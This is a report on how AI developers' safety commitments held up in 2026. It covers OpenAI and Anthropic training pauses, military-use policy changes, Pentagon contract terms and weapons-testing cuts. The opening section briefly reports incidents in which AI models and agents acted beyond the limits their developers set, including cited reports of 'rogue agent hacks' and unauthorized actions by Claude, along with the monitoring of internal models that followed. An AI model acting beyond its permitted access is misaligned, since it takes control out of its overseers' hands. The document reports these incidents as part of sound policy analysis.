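OpenAI and Anthropic both said they paused some training in 2026, even though a developer under competitive pressure should be most reluctant to give up time. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks and affected some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic disclosed around the end of August that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). These pauses followed incidents in which models got beyond the limits their developers had set.

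OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the incidents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for safeguards at that level during development as well as before release, so slowing down was in keeping with what OpenAI had promised in 2025. Critics of the competitor clause should acknowledge this point in the framework's favour.

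OpenAI also increased its monitoring of the models it uses internally. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run those models, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that did no monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays". While the second pause was in force, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It said a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants, was an aspiration. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had cut off live internet access during frontier training and could stop a model's output within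 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic's summer pause also disrupted its commercial work. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security goals before its members could return to their old jobs.

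Because the two companies paused at about the same time, each lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. Both had also endorsed the July statement on pacing. The summer pauses are therefore stronger evidence that two leading companies will slow down together when both are alarmed than that a company will accept a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test of whether competition weakens safety commitments. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months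 apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to making them safer. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build more capable ones.

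Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic had begun trading on the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is only weak evidence that markets reward safety, because many things move a newly listed share in a single morning. Investors may have judged that a careful company was less likely to face a ruinous accident, or that six weeks would make little difference to its profits.

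Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy of a race to the top. He accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom, a danger he calls "very real", but says the company has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, to stay true to its mission. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and that even the best practice it sets for others is "still woefully inadequate".

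In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it held back training twice before the end of the year. It was more cautious than its new framework required. The promise would still have been useful, because without it the company can choose not to pause, and outsiders may not know in time to object. In mid-August, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. About two weeks later, the company revealed that it had paused for several weeks.

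### Telling the causes apart

Companies seldom change a policy for a single reason, and competition, new knowledge, law and incidents can all contribute to the same change. The table lists each developer's stated reason and the evidence that would help test it.

| Change | The developer's explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | Rivals would not pause, tests were ambiguous and governments had not acted | Internal estimates of when it would have had to pause and what that would have cost |
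| Anthropic exempts insiders from its security standard | Insider theft adds little to the main danger | Security assessments written before it set the launch date |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | A rival's unsafe release changes the risk that safeguards can prevent | Whether it meets its own conditions if it uses the clause |
| OpenAI shortens its tests | Automation makes tests faster | How often people find dangerous abilities after release that longer tests would have caught |
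| OpenAI pauses training | Incidents and evidence of a more dangerous model | Whether it resumed because it had met its safety goals or because a rival was gaining |

The kinds of commitments that weakened are some evidence of why they did. If developers were only learning more about the risks, we would expect them to tighten some burdensome commitments and loosen some easy ones. Competition should instead weaken promises that slow a developer down or hurt its market position, while duties to write reports survive or grow. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite fits this pattern well. It withdrew the promises to pause and to defend its models against hostile states, both very burdensome, and added Risk Reports and a Roadmap, which are much easier to produce. OpenAI's shortening of its tests also fits. But a developer might also drop a burdensome promise because it had learned that no company could keep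 it, and RAND's doubts about the highest level of security give Anthropic some support here.

The pauses do not fit this pattern, since they delayed both companies. Incidents caused most of them. An accident or near miss gives a company a new reason to be careful and makes rivals, employees and regulators more tolerant of delay. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the November delay. His explanation was closer to new knowledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he had written that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

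Legal risk may have affected how Anthropic drafted its new voluntary policy, but it was probably not the main reason for the rewrite. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to remove promises they might not keep. But Anthropic maintains a separate document to comply with such laws.

Anthropic's next actions may provide the most informative evidence. It has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting while customers move elsewhere.

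## Have AI developers dropped limits on military use for money?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each deleted or relaxed a rule against military use of their AI, and Anthropic made exceptions to its own rules. The Pentagon contracts that followed were very small compared with the companies' other sales. If the companies acted for money, it was mostly money they hoped to earn later or feared losing elsewhere.

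### The clauses in order

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's supply of AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then published a list of uses of AI that the company would not pursue. According to DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, the list included weapons, anything else designed mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms.

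This pledge allowed some military work. Pichai said at the time that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In 2022, while the pledge was still in force, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

OpenAI's rule was broader. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The company then removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI kept a rule against using its service to "develop or use weapons".

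OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and hoped to pursue some national security work. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools to secure open-source software, and it told Army Technology that the old wording left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. That is a good reason for a cybersecurity exception, but it does not explain why OpenAI deleted the whole phrase. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not work directly on weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, noticed that the policy now emphasized obeying the law more than safety. Two years later, the Pentagon made legality the only test in its "any lawful use" term.

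OpenAI still had its weapons rule when it won its first large Pentagon contract in June 2025. The contract covered office work and front-line operations. An OpenAI official said every use had to comply with policies that "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

Anthropic changed its rules through exceptions for particular customers. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as detecting preparations for an attack early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on designing or using weapons, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies, and the exception covered only models in a lower danger tier of Anthropic's safety framework. The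 company considers how much democratic oversight agencies face when deciding which ones qualify, according to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*.

The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its remaining restrictions, the company agreed to drop all except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had already loosened its rules considerably before this refusal, for which it is now best known.

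Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", according to NDTV. In November 2024 Meta kept the clause but exempted American defence agencies and their contractors, along with similar bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He wrote that Meta wanted to support the security of the country where it had succeeded. He also expected the world to settle on one standard for open models and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese.

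Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted an older version of Llama for defence work. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta could do little to enforce its ban on military use in China, while American contractors who respected the ban could not use the model for defence work. That is a reasonable argument for the exemption, although the news also gave Meta a reason to make a public show of loyalty.

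In February 2025, Google removed its list of prohibited AI uses, which had included weapons. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post that described a "global competition" for AI leadership, according to Fortune (2025), and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". They thus gave rivalry between countries as a reason for dropping the pledge, but did not argue that it was costing Google sales.

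In spring 2026 OpenAI, xAI and Google all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, so it would bring in at most $25 million a quarter on average. Anthropic's total revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even at its ceiling, the contract would have supplied about 1.8% of the company's revenue in the earlier quarter and 0.15% in the later one.

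The $200 million ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend. By August 2025 it had committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The contract entry runs to July 2027, but the Pentagon estimated in its own notice that the work would end in July 2026. Spending the full amount in one year would double the shares.

Anthropic expected more revenue from the Pentagon than this one agreement would bring. In March 2026 its head of public-sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company stood to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He expected more than $500 million in recurring revenue from all public-sector customers in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was trying to prove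 that the government had harmed it, so it had no reason to understate these figures.

The table compares each amount, as a quarterly average, with Anthropic's revenue. Revenue for early 2026, when the company refused the Pentagon's terms, is the nine-month total of $33.2 billion in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) minus revenue for the later quarters.

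| Government business | Per quarter | Share of Q3 2025 revenue ($1.4bn) | Share of Q1 2026 revenue ($4.6bn) | Share of Q3 2026 revenue ($17bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed by August 2025, over two years | $0.25m | 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| Contract ceiling, over two years | $25m | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Contract ceiling, over one year | $50m | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | $37.5m | – | 0.8% | 0.2% |
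| All expected public-sector sales | $125m | – | 2.7% | 0.7% |

By Nolan's account, ordinary price competition cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, through lower prices and contractual discounts. That is three times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract.

Relative to their size, the other companies had even less to gain, or only slightly more. Breaking Defense calculated that OpenAI's $200 million ceiling equalled 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company claimed in June 2025. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of that $200 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so $100 million a year would have added roughly 0.03%. Meta let people download Llama for free and received none of the 2025 awards.

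A small first contract can still be commercially valuable if it leads to bigger ones. OpenAI used the award to launch OpenAI for Government, an initiative to coordinate its public-sector work. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic's recurring revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company had projected this business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. If companies dropped their limits because they expected such growth, they did act for money, and the size of the first contract understates their financial incentive.

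But in September 2026 OpenAI agreed to give federal, state, local and tribal governments free access to its tools, for which it normally charges $15 per user per month, and to halve their usage charges. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) presents this as a way to help public servants and defend against cyberattacks. Software companies also commonly offer discounts to win customers who will find it hard to leave. Either way, OpenAI was willing to give up immediate revenue for access to government. Later revenue may also be smaller than the number of users suggests. The Pentagon's main AI platform attracted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to DW. If the department paid $15 a month for each of them, it would spend $234 million a year, only slightly more than the ceiling of a single 2025 award. Heavy use by automated agents could bring in much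 more.

### Access, good standing and China

The Pentagon offers AI companies more than revenue. Open's *The Claude War* lists legitimacy and access among Anthropic's gains from its 2025 agreement. Under that agreement, Anthropic was to adapt models using the Pentagon's data and exchange performance results with its staff, which no commercial customer could have offered. Anthropic's access also required a top-secret facility clearance, which it received only after 18 months of vetting. Because competitors can't quickly get the same access, a company that has it may be more willing to compromise on limits than the value of its contract would suggest.

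Good standing with the government also matters because Pentagon contracts are a small part of Washington's power over technology companies. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it was waiting for a court to decide on remedies in a Justice Department antitrust case against it. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. There is no public evidence of a bargain, and a wish to please the Trump administration cannot explain why OpenAI changed its policy a year earlier, under President Biden, or why Meta announced its exemption the day before the 2024 election.

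Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions against the company could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of the contract in dispute. Fear of such losses would be a much stronger financial motive for giving way than the contract itself. It may have influenced Google's decision to sign its classified agreement in April 2026, but it cannot have influenced the policy changes of 2024 and 2025, because no one had yet seen the government treat an American AI company this way.

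Investors could add to the pressure. Rao also warned that the dispute might undermine their confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, the Associated Press reported. A company with obligations this large depends on people believing that it will keep growing. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies have to list such dangers for investors, so the warning does not show that shareholders asked Anthropic to back down.

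All four companies cited patriotism, concern about rival powers, or both. These reasons are hard to test when they match a company's commercial interest, as they do when it sells to the Pentagon. They are easier to believe when acting on them costs the company money. Anthropic says it gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than its Pentagon contract could have paid. Cutting off those firms also hindered potential competitors and pleased Washington, so Anthropic had something to gain too. Still, the lost revenue makes it unlikely that Anthropic took on defence work mainly for the money from one contract.

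Meta's reasons were both patriotic and competitive. If Llama became the standard that other companies and governments built on, Meta would gain influence over the market without charging for the model. Clegg presented Llama's adoption as a standard as a benefit to the United States. Relaxing a limit to protect market position erodes a commitment even if the company isn't paid for it, and Meta's exemption is a plausible example.

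### Companies that depend on defence

Military contracts can make up a much larger share of revenue for a defence technology firm. Governments supplied about 55% of Palantir's revenue of $2.9 billion in 2024. Palantir took on much of the Maven work after Google left, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that would be about $255 million a year, or 9% of Palantir's 2024 revenue. Internal emails leaked in 2018 showed that Google had expected its own Maven work to grow to a similar amount, as much as $250 million a year, but that would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue at the time.

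Google could therefore afford to lose the business that its 2018 principles ruled out, but a company like Palantir could not have. Anduril and Helsing, which sell mainly to armed forces, are in a similar position to Palantir. None of the three ever promised to stay out of military work, so none had such a limit to drop. Helsing does say that it will supply only democracies, but a large enough order from a non-democracy could one day give it a financial reason to abandon that narrower limit.

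The comparison is weak evidence that dependence on military revenue leaves a company with fewer ethical limits, because people who objected to weapons would not have founded these companies. A better test would be a general-purpose developer whose military sales grew to a large share of its business. So far the developers have loosened their policies while those sales remained tiny, which suggests that they did not need to depend on Pentagon revenue to do so.

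### Employees

The 2018 protest at Google is the clearest case of employees stopping a sale. Thousands signed a petition, management let the Maven contract lapse, and the weapons pledge followed. The protest made Google wary of defence work for years, but Maven continued because the Pentagon found other suppliers.

Eight years later the same method failed. On 27 April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within hours, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It added the classified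 work by amending its $200 million agreement from 2025, so it did not need a new contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the agreement from inside, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how little influence he had. He says he wrote directly to the chief executive and took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Turner also proposed a framework for such decisions, which he says nobody evaluated. After the signing, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner is a disappointed participant, and Google's managers would probably tell the story differently, but his account suggests that support from a very senior colleague was not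 enough once the company had decided it wanted the agreement.

Several employees left after Google signed the agreement. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts and accused management of losing its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over existing military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026). There is no public sign that these departures led Google to cancel or narrow the agreement.

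Employees probably had more leverage in 2018 because far more of them protested and Google could withdraw without falling out with the government. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so managers could say that a rival would do the work anyway. The protests may still have affected the details of Google's agreement. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the agreement mentions limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto a use. It also requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which makes those limits worth much less. Outsiders cannot tell whether employees won the limits.

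Staff also tried to help a competitor keep its limits. S&P Global reported that dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit in a personal capacity. They argued that punishing Anthropic would set a dangerous precedent for American technology companies. The brief may have strengthened Anthropic's case, but it did not directly limit what their own employers sold.

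### Customers

Consumers rewarded Anthropic's refusal, at least briefly. During the dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT in the App Store rankings and was reportedly gaining more than a million sign-ups a day, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic's Legal Battle with the US Department of Defense*. If that rate lasted for a month and one new user in a hundred bought a $20 monthly subscription, the extra revenue would be about $18 million a quarter, not far below the maximum the Pentagon contract could have paid in an average quarter. Some of those people would have joined anyway, and the conversion rate is only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that public goodwill can help a developer with a large consumer business make up the revenue lost from a modest military contract.

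Some business customers, by contrast, reduced their business with Anthropic. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, told the court that it had cited the "situation" with the Pentagon. These customers were worried about relying on a supplier that the government was trying to exclude, and may not have disagreed with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance.

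So customers put pressure on both sides, and people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude did not stop OpenAI from supplying the Pentagon.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft is a rare example of a large supplier withdrawing services from a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

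Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acted only after journalists documented a specific use that broke its terms, and Smith credited their reporting. The protests made the subject harder to ignore, but the protesters seem to have needed the journalists' evidence to succeed. Employees who object to classified work for the Pentagon will rarely have comparable evidence.

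Microsoft was also enforcing a rule it already had, and the customer was a foreign one whose business it could replace. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

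## Do military buyers ask for reliability or for speed?

The Pentagon asks for both, often in the same contract. But since 2025, its leaders have set deadlines and measures for speed while cutting the office that checks whether weapons work. Its rules still require weapons testing, and at least one of its officials has objected in writing to a system that a supplier delivered quickly.

### How the Pentagon buys a model

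Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard contract clauses and a procedure for disputes. The Pentagon's four agreements of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are instead prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the standard rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. In such an agreement, Tillipman writes, "the guardrails are whatever the parties negotiate". The two sides can leave out a test unless a law or a Pentagon policy separately requires one.

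These agreements offer terms that AI firms want, which gives the Pentagon a reason to use them that is unrelated to avoiding tests. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its normal contract law. They wanted contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and change as the work went on, which also suits a technology that engineers keep retraining.

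The purchase of a frontier model has typically gone through five stages:

1. The company and the Pentagon agree on a prototype and a spending ceiling. The Pentagon commits only a small part of the money at first.
2. They amend the agreement as the work changes. One amendment to OpenAI's agreement added a year and raised its recorded value by a single dollar, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov. Others matter more, since both OpenAI and Google moved onto classified networks by amending their 2025 agreements.
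3. An official grants an authorization to operate, the security approval that software needs before it runs on a military network.
4. Staff begin using the model, either directly from the developer or inside another contractor's product. Claude reached classified users through Palantir's Maven. In such cases, a private contract between the two companies may set the terms of use.
5. The developer releases a newer model, and the Pentagon installs it.

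The Pentagon can test a system at several points along the way, but it can also shorten or avoid most of these checks.

| Check | When it applies | How the Pentagon can shorten or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests named in the agreement | When the two sides negotiate them | Leave them out, or amend the agreement |
| Security approval | Before software runs on a network | Accept an approval that another office has already given |
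| Developmental testing, to find faults during design | While engineers are building the system | Waive any requirement that is not in statute |
| Operational testing, under realistic conditions | Before troops receive a major weapon | Use a fast-track programme, or remove it from the independent test office's list |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Before development and fielding of an autonomous weapon | Use the model only to advise people, so that the directive does not apply |

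These checks suit missiles better than general-purpose models. A model that summarises intelligence is neither a major weapons programme nor an autonomous weapon, so the military could deploy it on a classified network with security approval but no independent test of how often it is wrong.

In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Emil Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok "way faster". He gave no error rates. He also said it had been a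 mistake to rely on one model, because the leading company may change from month to month. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable if one fails, but each new model needs testing.

### What the contracts contain

The Intercept, a news outlet, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of records on the four agreements. Many of the pages were heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also provided for a two-way exchange of information. That could make the models more reliable, because developers will struggle to correct failures in military use that they never learn about.

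The companies also had to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. A developer knows its own model best, but it also has a product to sell. The clause is still evidence that the Pentagon wanted to hear about dangers, although forecasting risks doesn't require a model to meet any standard.

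A more controversial clause in one version of OpenAI's agreement called for the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI accepted the contents of an amendment with the same number.

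OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no page it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

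The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. Whether OpenAI accepted it remains disputed. The contract update that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. A more innocent reading is that the buyer wants a reliable model, one that doesn't refuse needlessly. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for air strikes, and a model that also refused to translate an intercepted message about a bomb would be useless to an intelligence analyst. But a model can also fail by answering when it should refuse, or by guessing when it does not know. A buyer who cared about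 all these errors would set a limit for each, and the wording that The Intercept published mentions only refusals.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives a more reassuring account of the company's classified work. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and will not supply models with the "guardrails off". It also published a clause requiring any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to first undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments. The clause is plainly a demand for reliability, but it comes from Directive 3000.09 and does not cover analysts' and planners' ordinary use of a model. Tillipman also asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked something that the "any lawful use" standard allowed, a question the published parts of the contract do not settle.

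### Speed as a purchasing standard

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made speed a formal basis for choosing suppliers. He told officials to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he ordered officials to measure how quickly the seven leading projects deploy AI and to report monthly to the deputy secretary. Most future funding would depend on data about how much people use a system and how it affects missions (Department of War).

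Measuring the effect on missions could capture some failures, but in the unclassified text Hegseth ordered no separate measure of errors or accidents. He did order benchmarks for "model objectivity", to exclude models with what he called ideological "tuning". Defense One titled its article on the strategy *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Michael summarized the strategy as "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

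Thirty days is a short time to test a frontier model. One of GPT-4's testers said some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. The Pentagon could start testing earlier if developers gave it access before release. Delay also carries risk, because newer models are often more accurate and a military that keeps using an old one will be exposed to its errors for longer.

Hegseth also argued that putting AI in users' hands brings feedback "within days not years". Learning from users this way is sound for an office assistant, because they can correct a bad summary. It is much harder to justify for a system that proposes targets, because the mistakes it learns from may harm people outside the Pentagon.

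The "any lawful use" directive concerns reliability as well as ethics. The Pentagon asked OpenAI to allow all lawful uses of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff. According to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), this meant that the company could not impose restrictions "either for moral or technical reasons". A supplier that thinks its model is too inaccurate for a task can still warn the Pentagon, but it has no contractual right to forbid that use. The Pentagon then has to judge for itself whether the model is accurate enough, which requires testers. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

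The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drones under one headquarters, also has a tight schedule. The officials setting it up aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, less than nine months before the command is due to start. The command needs legislation, but the officials wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent). Its mission is to build unmanned systems rapidly and cheaply while "winning the cost exchange", or spending less on each attack than the enemy spends on stopping it. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing, but most deal with staffing and legal powers, so one would not expect them to mention it.

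A buyer that wants cheap drones in large numbers can rationally accept unreliable ones. If a drone costs $50,000 and works 60% of the time, it costs about $83,000 per success. If a missile costs $1 million and works 95% of the time, it costs about $1.05 million per success. Even if the drone worked only 10% of the time, it would cost $500,000 per success, less than half as much as the missile. But this calculation assumes that failed drones crash harmlessly. It leaves out the harm done when drones hit the wrong people, which a low price does not make up for.

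### Fewer people to check the results

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that he considered redundant or that the law did not require, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

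The number of programmes that the oversight office monitors fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The military had cancelled or merged some of the programmes removed, and the oversight office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight, so not all of them lost a check that they needed.

The remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had to cover more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that they thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also reports that a halt to work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Overworked staff have an interest in saying that they need colleagues, and they were describing a risk, which is weaker evidence than a weapon that failed because nobody had tested it. But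 CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during President Trump's first term, also doubted that about 30 people could do what the law requires.

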